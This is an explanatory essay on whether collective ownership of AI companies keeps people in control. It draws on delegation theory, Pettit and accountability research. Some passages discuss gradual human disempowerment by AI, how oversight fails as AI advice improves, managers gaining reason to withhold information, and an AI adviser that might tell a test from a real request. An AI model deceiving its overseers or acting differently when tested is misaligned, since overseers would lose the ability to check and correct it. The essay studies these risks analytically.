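# Collective ownership of AI: does it keep people in control, or move the delegation problem elsewhere?

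## What collective ownership of AI means and who would exercise it

Collective ownership of AI means that a state, a public body or a membership holds ownership rights in AI models, or in the companies and computers behind them, on behalf of many people instead of private investors. Private investors now own most of the industry. A handful of companies, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, decide which models to build, when to release them and what to charge, and any profit belongs to their shareholders. Supporters of collective ownership want to change who gets the money, who makes the decisions, or both.

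In 2026 the idea attracted people who agree on little else. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes a June proposal by the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders to take half the stock of AI companies for the public, because, he argued, their models draw on everybody's cultural output. In the same month, President Trump promised to talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public". In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares, which The Decoder valued at more than $40 billion. The news came days after Washington delayed one of OpenAI's models, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, though the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first pitched a government stake early in 2025.

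Interest in collective ownership of AI is broad but uneven. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) among the options if AI causes unprecedented unemployment. Canada, the UK, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have started to plan such funds with a focus on AI, according to Fortune (2026). The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further, calling for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). But Trump's remarks about government equity surprised some of the leading firms, four people told the Washington Examiner (*Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk*, 2026).

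These proposals differ in the control they offer as well as in size. OpenAI's version, which Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes at length, is a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this plan for sharing income as an early, exploratory idea. Sanders's bill would take voting shares, which carry a say in decisions as well as a claim on money.

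### What there is to own

The fullest treatment of the concept comes from the political theorist Markus Furendal. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) first argues that nobody can own AI in the broad sense, because it is a set of mathematical and statistical methods. A company can, however, own a particular system that applies those methods. Furendal's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI may license on whatever terms it likes. Investors or a state can also own the company itself. Computing power can be owned too, because chips and data centres are physical property, although Furendal treats it mainly as a cost.

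Which of these the public would own matters a good deal. Models age quickly, so a state that owned only a model would soon own an outdated one. Owning the company brings the staff and the capacity to build the next model. Owning the data centres gives a say over who can train large models, but much less over what they train.

Cost explains much of why private companies came to dominate AI. Furendal reports estimates that Google spent about $900 to train its Transformer in 2017 and about $190 million to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, though he warns that such figures involve a lot of guesswork. Academic institutions produced most of the notable models until the mid-2010s, but in 2023 academia released 28 models while industry released 108.

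Furendal defines private ownership as property rights held by agents outside the state, and collective ownership as the same rights held by the state or another publicly controlled body. He adds that the distinction is blurred in practice. Tax law already gives the state part of a private firm's profits, and safety law already limits what the firm may do with its machines. Ownership is better understood as a bundle of rights (to use a thing, exclude others from it, sell it, and take its income) that law can divide among several holders.

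The public could receive income from AI without owning it. According to Furendal, the argument from shared data shows that AI companies owe the public compensation, which might be paid through a capital grant or a basic income. He finds the case for changing the owner strongest where private owners of AI could grow powerful enough to undermine democratic institutions. The case for ownership rather than taxation therefore depends heavily on concerns about control.

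### The forms, and who decides in each

Furendal's examples range from publicly funded prizes, whose winners would make their models freely available, to nationalisation. The table compares control under five forms of collective ownership and under a private company. It gives the usual arrangement for each, but particular statutes and charters vary.

| Form | Who votes | Who appoints the managers | Who receives the income |
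|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, for comparison | Shareholders, in proportion to their voting shares | A board that the shareholders elect | Shareholders |
| Majority state stake | A minister or state agency, which can outvote the private shareholders | A board that the state can choose | The treasury and the private shareholders, in proportion to their shares |
| Diversified public fund | The fund's managers, as one shareholder among many in each company | Each company's own board; the government or legislature appoints the heads of the fund | The fund, then the state budget or citizens through a dividend |
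| Full nationalisation | Nobody outside government, since no private shares remain | The government, or a board that it names | The treasury |
| Publicly built model | No shares exist; the public funder sets the budget and the purpose | The funder, or the universities and institutes that do the work | Usually nobody; the public benefits by using the model |
| Cooperative or mutual | Members, usually with one vote each | A board that the members elect | Members, through wages, better prices or a share of the surplus |

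The table leaves out small state stakes because their effect depends almost entirely on their terms. The nearest precedent for the OpenAI proposal is the 9.9 per cent stake that the US government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The agreed terms give the government almost no means of directing the company. Intel announced that the holding would be passive, with no board seat or special information rights, and that the government would vote with the board on nearly all matters. The stake has still done very well as an investment, with Intel's shares up by almost 400 per cent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

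A diversified fund has a milder version of the same limitation. Spreading money over many companies protects the public against the failure of any one of them, but it also means the fund can seldom choose a company's board. The Decoder reports that the plan under discussion with OpenAI is modeled on Alaska's fund, which is best known for paying residents a yearly dividend.

A state can commission its own model instead of going through the AI companies. Furendal mentions European interest in a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European governments jointly fund, and he points to the Apollo programme as evidence that governments can pay for very expensive research when they want to. A publicly built model could serve as a public option, a service that the public sector runs alongside private ones as an alternative and a standard for comparison. Switzerland already has such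 a model, called Apertus.

Cooperatives are an awkward case of collective ownership. Their members vote as equals, which few shareholders do, but the members may be a few hundred employees. A worker-owned AI company would be collectively owned in the sense used here, yet almost everyone else would be excluded from ownership.

### Delegation

The owners do not run what they own in any of these forms. Millions of citizens cannot review training plans, so they delegate, giving someone else the power to decide or act for them. Economists and political scientists call the one who delegates the principal and the one who acts the agent. When a patient has surgery, for example, the patient is the principal and the surgeon is the agent.

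Delegation goes wrong when the agent knows more than the principal about the work and also wants something different. Either condition alone is fairly harmless. A better-informed agent who shares the principal's aims is what the principal hoped to hire, and an agent with other aims who cannot hide anything will soon get caught. When both hold, the agent can pursue other aims while reporting that all is well.

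Furendal notes that owners can lack control under both private and public ownership. Shareholders own a large listed company together, but its managers and executives arguably hold the real control. If citizens do not control their state, a small political elite can abuse property that formally belongs to everyone.

Agents also delegate. A parliament empowers a minister, the minister appoints a board, and the board hires managers. This series of principals and agents between the owners and a decision is a chain of delegation, and each handover is a link.

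### One decision, from the voter to the engineer

When a company has trained a powerful new model, someone must decide whether to release it. OpenAI is a useful example of private ownership because it has published much of its procedure for such decisions.

The voter's chain of delegation has two links and ends outside the company. Voters elect a president and a Congress, who direct officials who can hold back a release. OpenAI must obey these officials but does not act on their behalf, so voters can use this route to obstruct a release but not to choose what the company builds. This is Furendal's complaint about private ownership, that citizens can only react to the important decisions or try to limit them.

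A separate chain runs inside OpenAI. A nonprofit foundation has the sole power to appoint and remove the directors of the business, according to Transformer's 2025 article *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The directors appoint the executives, who direct the engineers and safety staff. This chain has three links, the same number as in an ordinary company with shareholders at the top.

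The release decision then goes back up the chain. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards on a dangerous capability are good enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees the outcome, and the Delaware attorney general secured a commitment that this committee could halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would permit it. This is a strong check on paper, but Transformer also reported that the boards of the foundation and the business were virtually identical at the time and that their members largely deferred to Altman, which would leave the board's oversight with little independent force.

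If the state became the majority owner, the engineers, safety group and executives would stay where they were, and new links would be added above them. The chain would have five links, in which voters elect a legislature, the legislature empowers a minister, the minister chooses the board, the board hires the executives, and the executives direct the engineers. If a public fund held the shares, its managers would stand between the minister and the board, making six links. A ministry that ran a nationalised laboratory directly, without a board, would have four. A cooperative would need only three, though its chain would start with its members rather than the electorate.

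A rough calculation suggests why the number of links matters. If each link passed on the principal's wishes intact nine times in ten, and the links failed independently, three links would deliver the original wishes about 73 per cent of the time, five links about 59 per cent and six about 53 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real links differ and a good one can repair the damage done by a bad one. They also leave out the main argument for public ownership, which is that the chain begins with the public. Even if OpenAI's three links worked perfectly, they would deliver the wishes of a foundation board that no voter chose.

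Public ownership also changes the voter's original chain of delegation, because the government that judges whether a model is safe to release would profit from releasing it. Axios makes this point even about a 5 per cent stake, and Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) objects that public shareholding would tie the public interest to company profits and valuations.

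### When some of the agents are machines

So far every agent in the chain has been a person. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation step by step, without any sudden takeover by machines. In their account, institutions serve people tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AI does that work better or more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people, and competition punishes any firm or state that still keeps humans in charge. Deliberate steering then weakens too. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and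 what existing law says, and oversight boards might remain in place with little control over the systems that carry out policy. The argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, chiefly oil-rich "rentier" states, which need little tax from their citizens and answer to them less. It is a reasoned forecast, and others may reasonably give it less weight.

Collective ownership would give voters a way to influence AI companies that they do not have now, but it would not settle who, or what, does the work at each step between the voters and the company. A minister might ask an AI system to summarise the safety file, a fund with holdings in thousands of companies might let software cast its votes, and a board might rely on tests that one model ran on another. Each would be delegating to an agent that may know far more than they do and whose aims they cannot easily check. A state that lived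 on AI dividends would also have reason to neglect its citizens, much like the states that Kulveit and colleagues worry about, which live on taxes from AI profits.

Does collective ownership keep people in control of AI, or does it move the delegation problem to a new set of agents, some of them machines?

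## Why ownership does not guarantee control

The hope behind collective ownership of AI comes down to a short argument.

1. Whoever owns an AI company decides what it does.
2. Under collective ownership, the public owns the company.
3. So the public decides what the company does.

The conclusion follows only if "owns" means the same thing in both premises. It may not, because the owner in the first premise is whoever can use the votes, while the owner in the second is whoever ought to benefit from them.

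Furendal gives two democratic reasons for wanting the conclusion to be true. The first is that the electorate never authorised AI companies to make such large decisions and cannot hold them to account. He thinks this is a problem even if the people who run the companies are conscientious and their aims happen to match the public's. The second draws on the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1985 that if democracy is the right way to govern a state, it "must also be justified in governing economic enterprises". On the most radical reading, people should have a direct say in the decisions that apply to them, so the public must become the actual owner.

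Furendal also worries about the power of rich companies, which lobby governments and limit what they dare to attempt. When capital can move abroad, politicians avoid taxes that voters would like, and poorer regions offer tax breaks to attract jobs. A powerful enough AI company could in this way weaken the regulations meant to restrain it. Furendal therefore thinks the problem calls for a change of owner, not just higher taxes. He makes a good case that control from outside the company may fail, but he says much less about why control from inside would succeed.

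### What an owner acquires

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) gives economists a precise version of the claim that owners decide. It defines ownership as holding residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide whatever contracts leave open. These rights matter because no contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies, the book sells well, and the contract does not mention a second print run. Whoever owns the printing press has the right to decide on that run.

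A licence can require particular safety tests, but nobody can list in advance every choice about which abilities to develop in a model, which customers to turn away or when to abandon a project. The owner makes the choices the licence leaves open, so public ownership could add to regulation.

Grossman and Hart's theory supports the first premise less than it seems to. They explicitly do not distinguish ownership from control, so in their theory owners decide by definition. They also assume that both sides know the same facts, and that a change of owner does not by itself make anything new observable. They argue that a parent company could arrange the same audits of a subsidiary by contract if the two were separate firms, unless the right to audit is one of the rights the contract left open. A state that bought an AI company would therefore gain many rights to decide, but not necessarily much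 knowledge to guide its decisions.

In an older line of research, Means (1931) studied owners who did not make the decisions. *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which laid the groundwork for his classic 1932 book with the lawyer Adolf Berle, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, divided ownership into interests (the expectation of benefiting from a business) and powers over it. A child who inherits a firm has the interests, while a guardian has the powers. Means argued that control of a large corporation lies with whoever can actually select the board. The Van Sweringen brothers invested less than $20 million in a pyramid of holding companies and controlled eight railroads with assets of over $2 billion, although nearly all the money belonged to people with no say.

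Dissent's *The Corporation in America* summarises Berle and Means as concluding that ordinary stockholders are passive and that their only real power is to sell their shares. Citizens would lack even that power over a nationalised laboratory, and a minister would vote their shares for them, as a guardian would for a child.

Some owners do make the decisions at their companies. Means's example was Henry Ford, whose family held all the stock of the company he ran. Furendal notes that Mark Zuckerberg is the controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook. Ownership brings control when one person holds the votes and also knows the business. A state with a majority stake would hold the votes, but it would still depend on managers for most of its information about the business.

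### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model what happens when the owner and the agent know different things. They distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

The owner and the agent face several possible projects that look alike at first. At least one would be so harmful that neither of them would pick blindly. Both study the projects, and the owner learns which is best with probability E, the agent with probability e. An informed owner chooses the best project, whatever the agent proposes. An uninformed owner accepts an informed agent's proposal, because it is likely to be better than guessing or doing nothing. If neither is informed, they undertake no project.

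The agent therefore holds real authority with probability (1 − E)e, although the owner can legally overrule every proposal. Suppose the best project is worth 1 to the owner, and the agent's choice is also best for the owner with probability α and otherwise worth nothing. The owner's expected benefit before the cost of effort is then E + (1 − E)eα.

Now suppose the owner is a ministry, the agent is the management of a state-owned AI company, and the managers acquire much better AI systems. The managers' chance of finding the best option rises from 0.5 to 0.95. Because the ministry now receives good proposals on nearly everything, it checks less, and its own chance of finding the best option falls from 0.6 to 0.1. These numbers are illustrative.

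| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Owner learns the best option (E) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent learns the best option (e) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Owner decides | 60% | 10% |
| Agent decides | 20% | 85.5% |
| Nothing happens | 20% | 4.5% |
| Owner's expected benefit if α = 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Owner's expected benefit if α = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

If the managers' choices suit the ministry nine times in ten, it loses most of its control but gets better results. If their choices suit it only half the time, it loses control and gets worse results. The break-even point is about 76% of the time.

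In Aghion and Tirole's model, the gain from a little more checking is 1 − αe. With α at 0.9, the managers' new systems cut that gain from 0.55 to 0.145, so it is sensible for the ministry in the first case to check much less. But if α is really 0.5, the gain after the change is 0.525, and the ministry should go on checking almost as hard as before. The bad outcome of 0.53 therefore occurs when an owner trusts the agent too much or has no time to check. An owner who rarely checks also has few chances to discover that this trust is misplaced.

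The example favours delegation by assuming that an unsuitable choice does the owner no harm. If an unsuitable choice did as much harm as a suitable one did good, the expected benefit to an owner who trusted the agent and was right only half the time would fall from 0.60 to 0.10.

Good results are not enough by Furendal's standard either. He objected that private companies need authority from the public, even when their interests match the public's. If the public gets what it wants in 87 cases out of 100 but its representatives decide only 10 of them, the results mostly match its interests, but very little of the authority comes from the public.

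The ministry could also use AI, which might raise E again, but only if its system gave it information that the managers did not control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. A ministry and the company it oversees could easily rely on the same supplier, or the ministry could rely on a system that the company had built. Experiments would be needed to find out whether officials check less when they have AI advice, because this cannot be worked out from the model.

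Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that give the agent real authority while the owner keeps every legal right, and most of them would apply to a public owner of AI. Overloaded owners approve proposals they don't understand. Owners also review urgent decisions less carefully, especially when a product will soon be obsolete, as AI models will. When many people share the returns, each has less reason to check because each receives only a small part of any gain, although several checkers can still be better than one if the effort of checking rises steeply as one person does more of it. Where several ministries share authority, the agent can sometimes play them off against each other.

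The most awkward result is that AI can give subordinates a reason to withhold information from the owner. In the model, a subordinate gains from keeping the owner informed only if the chance that the owner's favourite option suits the subordinate exceeds the subordinate's own chance of finding the best option. Suppose managers would be content with the ministry's choice nine times in ten. If their own chance of success is 0.5, they benefit from sharing what they know. If AI raises that chance to 0.95, they do better to withhold information, since they can nearly always get exactly what they want.

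Aghion and Tirole do not regard all this as a malfunction, because an owner who interferes less encourages the agent to work harder at finding good projects. They show that a well-run firm may deliberately overload its boss for that reason. Their model leaves out a good deal, including any owner who values deciding for its own sake, but it shows that the first premise can be true in law and mostly false in practice, even when nobody breaks a rule.

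### From the state to the public

Even if a government controlled its AI company, public ownership would keep people in control only if the state acted for the public. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control as held by several parties at once, and points out that a government's control can grow at the expense of the people's. The total amount of control is not fixed, so the government and the people can also lose control at the same time.

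Kulveit and colleagues rest much of their argument on the state's need for its citizens. They draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need drove states to become more inclusive. Rulers who wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even tax collection relies mostly on people complying without being forced.

They then discuss state redistribution in general, but their argument applies directly to collective ownership. If automation leaves people without wages and the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, citizens lose economic influence over the state, and the state gains economic leverage over them. People no longer depend on AI companies, but they depend more heavily on a government that needs them less.

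Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, base a similar argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Unlike a government funded by income tax, which benefits from educating its people, one funded by oil can neglect them. Drago and Laine expect a state funded by AI income to have the same incentive. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI will not run out and could replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state must employ. They suggest treating the make-up of state revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

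The evidence from oil states is less uniform than the word "curse" implies. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. The Omani figures are hard to reconcile with *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, which lists Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine argue, however, that a ruler who buys off the public can stop doing so, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones would make revolt much less of a threat. They also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided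 the damage. Norway, a democracy with a very large income from assets, is the usual example.

The intelligence curse is therefore not an argument for leaving AI in private ownership. A state that taxed private AI companies heavily would have the same reason to neglect its people as a state that owned the companies. Public ownership may give the government a larger share of AI income, which increases the danger where democracy is weak. Paying dividends directly to citizens, as OpenAI's proposed fund might, would reduce that danger only while voters could stop the government from keeping the money.

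### Can owners who do nothing else stay in charge?

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge asks whether humans would remain in charge if AI did the work and humans owned all the capital. He compares these owners to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and dominated politics at the start of the Industrial Revolution but became a minor force within one or two centuries, often without violence.

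Part of his explanation is that capital changed form. Land gave way to factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms that the old owners did not own. Diversifying would not have saved them, because nobody can buy shares in a company before it exists or offers them. A public fund that held today's largest AI companies would run the same risk if the next important company were a newcomer.

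Millidge also argues that the original owners' share shrinks as growth compounds. If existing owners capture 99 per cent of new value in each round of growth and newcomers get the other 1 per cent, the original owners' share falls geometrically, to half after about 69 rounds. He thinks incumbents really capture less than half of new value, which would make the decline much faster. The original owners could still grow richer throughout, because a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy can be worth more every year.

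His last reason, which Means and Aghion and Tirole had already given, is that managers know more than investors and care more about their own company. AI managers would widen that gap, so humans might lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

This argument combines simple arithmetic with a historical analogy that is loose in places. The aristocrats lost to other people, who could own property and vote. AI systems would have to acquire wealth of their own, or run companies that had escaped their human owners, before the compounding could begin, and a law against AI systems owning wealth would slow it. Millidge himself expects human political power to outlast human economic power. This offers some reassurance to supporters of public ownership, because a state, unlike a shareholder, can tax the new companies that its fund failed to buy.

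### Replies in defence of public ownership

Private shareholders also have trouble controlling a company they don't understand. The ignorance of collective owners is therefore no reason to prefer private ownership, under which most people are not owners and have no vote.

Private owners usually want something that is easy to measure, which makes control easier. Aghion and Tirole describe how General Electric's headquarters in the 1980s left its mature businesses largely alone, relying on budgets and bonuses, but stayed closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good performance was harder to define. What a public wants from AI (safety, fair access, jobs, income) is harder still to define, so a public owner would need to know more than a private one to exercise the same control.

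Other critics reject Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that governments, markets and cultures are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, asks "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" Some evidence supports his doubt. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost, though other scholars dispute how often the groups disagreed. If institutions respond only weakly to the public today, there is less responsiveness for AI to destroy. But that is poor support for collective ownership, because it means state control was already an unreliable form of public control.

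Cowen also expects AI to remain decentralised, with many owners and lasting checks and balances, and sees no reason why American and Chinese systems would collude against humans. He seems right about collusion, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition alone is enough for people to lose control, because firms and states each have their own reasons to hand over more work to AI.

The most useful reply is that law can restrict agents. A statute can require a human decision at certain points or ban some uses of AI, and Millidge thinks such rules could be very powerful. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, a rule that narrows what the agent may choose raises α, the chance that the agent's choice suits the owner. *Position* adds that governments should pass such laws, including taxes on AI, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

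Law works best when people can specify in advance what would count as wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with cases such as tax evasion and embezzlement, where more checking makes people behave better. When choosing among new projects, however, nobody knows the right answer until someone has investigated the options. An AI company faces both kinds of decision. Parliament can forbid it to sell a model that fails a specified test, and inspectors can catch violations. But whether to build a more capable model next year, and for what purpose, is a residual decision, meaning one the law leaves to the owner. The owner can make it only with information that the company's managers and their AI systems are best placed to supply.

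## What democratic control of a delegated body requires

If owning an organisation does not guarantee control of it, control needs a separate definition. That definition should fit any delegated body, meaning an organisation that decides things on the public's behalf, such as a central bank, a broadcaster or an AI company. The most useful question about any of these bodies' decisions is whether the outcome would have been different if the public had wanted something else.

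A single decision is seldom enough to answer that question, because a body that follows the public's wishes will make the same choice as one that happens to share them. The five tests below split the question into parts that are easier to check.

| Test | What it requires | What people can mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The public sets the purpose, and decisions change when the public's wishes change | A body that has so far wanted what the public wanted |
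| Information | Overseers can find out what the body does from sources it does not control | A thorough annual report that the body wrote about itself |
| Override | Overseers can reverse a decision and dismiss those responsible, in practice as well as in law | A legal power that nobody could afford to use |
| Replacement | The work could go to another agent, human or machine, at a bearable cost | A right to change supplier when only one supplier exists |
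| Equal say | The owners share influence, and no small group holds most of it | A vote for everyone and private access for a few |

### Direction

In *On the People's Terms*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes control from influence. Someone waving their arms in a busy junction influences the traffic but only causes chaos, while a police officer doing the same controls it because the cars go where the officer wants. Similarly, a public body might constantly react to public opinion, dropping unpopular plans and rewording its announcements, without the public controlling its direction.

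The chapter *Democratic control* (Pettit, 2013) argues that people control a state only if their influence is "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious". Each citizen must have some influence, and that influence must work without depending on anybody's goodwill. The influence must also push the state in a direction that is acceptable to people, or at least to those prepared to live with others on equal terms.

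*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) explains why a ruler's goodwill is not enough. People under a benevolent despot may have just and efficient laws, but only for as long as the despot is willing. Pettit quotes the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney: "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". His historical example is from 1766, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, as its American colonists had asked, but also declared that it had full power to make laws binding them, and the colonists were still furious. In Pettit's view, a reliably virtuous ruler would be only a partial improvement, because people can lose their virtue or fail to act on it, and power tends to corrupt them.

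A machine might not have those weaknesses. Pettit considers a state directed by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He replies that no robot could keep the law up to date as technology, culture and people's interests changed, a claim that was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. His other reply applies however capable the robot is. Somebody has to decide to install it, and unless people can later question and reverse that decision, future generations will live under the will of those who made it.

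Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, arrive at a similar condition from the debate over autonomous weapons. They say that a system under meaningful human control must track the relevant human reasons, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons, or the facts, had been different. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a public body with an excellent record could be doing what the public wants without responding to the public's wishes. The way to find out is to look at occasions when those wishes changed, or when they differed from what the body would have done anyway.

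The public's wishes are not always clear. Suppose a state AI company has a surplus and could spend it on cheaper access, on safety research or on a refund to taxpayers. A third of citizens rank the options in that order. Another third prefer safety, then the refund, then access, and the rest prefer the refund, then access, then safety. Two-thirds of citizens therefore prefer access to safety, two-thirds prefer safety to the refund, and two-thirds prefer the refund to access. Whichever option the company chooses, most people would prefer a different one. The political theorist Sean Ingham (2013) uses a similar case about a war to show that a government that refused every option most people ranked below another would have no options left. In *Rule by multiple majorities*, Ingham argues that popular control does not require a single popular will, because several overlapping majorities can have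 control at once. The direction test should therefore require decisions to respond to public opinion rather than to match majority opinion. The company in the example would fail the test if it would choose cheaper access however citizens ranked the options.

### Information

The sociologist Max Weber thought that elected politicians lose control of the experts they delegate to, because officials protect their position by keeping what they know secret. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, the political scientists Lupia and McCubbins (1994) accept this danger but think politicians can keep control. Legislatures nearly always keep the right to reverse what officials do. Delegation becomes abdication, they argue, only when legislators know too little to tell the officials' helpful actions from the harmful ones.

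Legislators can watch officials themselves, ask them for a report, or listen to somebody else who knows. Watching uses up the time that delegation was supposed to save. Officials have the facts but may prefer to hide them, and outsiders may have their own reasons to mislead. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, called direct inspection "police patrol" oversight and reliance on complaints "fire alarm" oversight. Bawn summarises their argument in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*. The US Congress did not necessarily lack control just because it seemed to do little inspecting, since interest groups and constituents would complain when an agency misbehaved, and officials knew it. Bawn objects that the people who raise the alarm by definition have something at stake.

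Lupia and McCubbins therefore ask when a legislator who knows little can learn from an informant who may be lying. In their model, any of four conditions can help: the informant faces a penalty for lying, somebody has given up something of value to act, the informant wants the same things as the legislator, or someone can check the claim. If none of these holds, the legislator learns nothing.

They stress that legislators can learn something even when the penalty is small or uncertain. Suppose an auditor catches one lie in five, and a lobby group caught lying must pay £5 million. Lying then costs the group £1 million on average, so legislators can rule out any lie that would earn it less than that, but not one worth £50 million. Deterring that lie at the same detection rate would take a penalty of more than £250 million.

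Better checking is usually the easier remedy. A legislature can listen to informants who are known to oppose each other, since each then expects the other to expose a lie, or it can employ its own checker. In 1921, Congress created the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) to examine agencies' books. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that legislators who will never know as much as the experts can sometimes still make the decisions they would have made with that knowledge.

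"Sometimes" is a fair summary of what they prove. Their model assumes a given chance that a checker will reveal the truth, but for a public AI company, securing that chance is the hard part. If an auditor tested the company's model with another model from the same developer, the two might share blind spots, and the real chance of catching a false claim would then be much lower than the official one.

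### Override, and somebody to answer for the decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing documents does not meet this definition, because nobody in particular has to read them or respond. The consequences can be informal and need not come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, usually cannot punish anyone, but it can report to a parliament that can.

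Bovens also describes the "problem of many hands". Policies pass through many committees and desks, and officials often leave before anyone discovers that their ideas did not work. The organisation's actions then result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", and overseers may be unable to find a responsible person to dismiss.

Automation adds another version of this problem, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address with a condition they call tracing. It requires at least one human who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. In one of their examples, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no single person meets both requirements. A person who only presses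 a button when a light comes on does not meet the condition either. Any public body that keeps "a human in the loop" should be able to name someone who meets both requirements.

### Replacement and equal say

None of these writers treats replacement as a separate condition, but some of their arguments depend on it. Pettit argues that freedom to leave a country is not enough to make its government legitimate, because every other country might dominate those who leave too. Similarly, a ministry that can switch AI suppliers gains little if it would depend just as heavily on the new one.

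Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who finds in an emergency that the aircraft's automatic systems prevent him from avoiding a collision. He may still be responsible if he could have checked the systems before take-off and did not. A public owner is in a similar position if it dismisses the last employees who could do the work without the machine. It may then have no choice but to rely on the machine, but it could have kept those employees. The replacement test therefore has to cover whether an alternative will still exist when somebody needs it.

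Control is democratic only if everyone has an equal say. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. A dictator could also pass the other four tests. In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit therefore calls for influence that everyone can access equally and a direction that is equally acceptable to everyone.

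Votes alone do not secure democratic control. An essay on Pettit from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, discusses one difficulty, the "sticky minority" that loses vote after vote, often for religious or ethnic reasons. Oversight by complaint is also biased. Bawn notes that Congress can make it easier for chosen groups to approach an agency, which gives extra influence to the interests Congress wants to help.

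### Three hard examples

Consider a parliament that has accepted every recommendation of an excellent adviser. The adviser may work out what voters want, in which case different voters would have got different laws. Or it may be that the adviser would have recommended the same laws to any voters, and these voters happen to want them. The parliament's record would be the same in both cases.

A long run of accepted recommendations is evidence about whether parliament is still checking them. If the adviser makes one mistake in every 100 recommendations and parliament catches them all, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will find nothing to reject in the first 100, but only a 5 per cent chance that it will find nothing in 300. A parliament that has accepted 1,000 in a row has either found an almost perfect adviser or stopped checking. It could find out which by hiring a rival, or by giving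 the same adviser a different goal and seeing whether the recommendations change, although this would prove little if the adviser could tell a test from a real request. An adviser who passed would still resemble Pettit's benevolent despot if parliament no longer knew enough to refuse, because the outcome would follow the public's wishes only for as long as the adviser chose to follow them.

A veto that has never been used can still give a minister a great deal of control, because managers who know the minister would block a plan may never propose it. Bovens holds that the possibility of sanctions is what matters, and that many actors change their plans because they expect a bad judgement. The colonists of 1766 also saw that an unused power matters, since they objected to one that Parliament was not then using against them.

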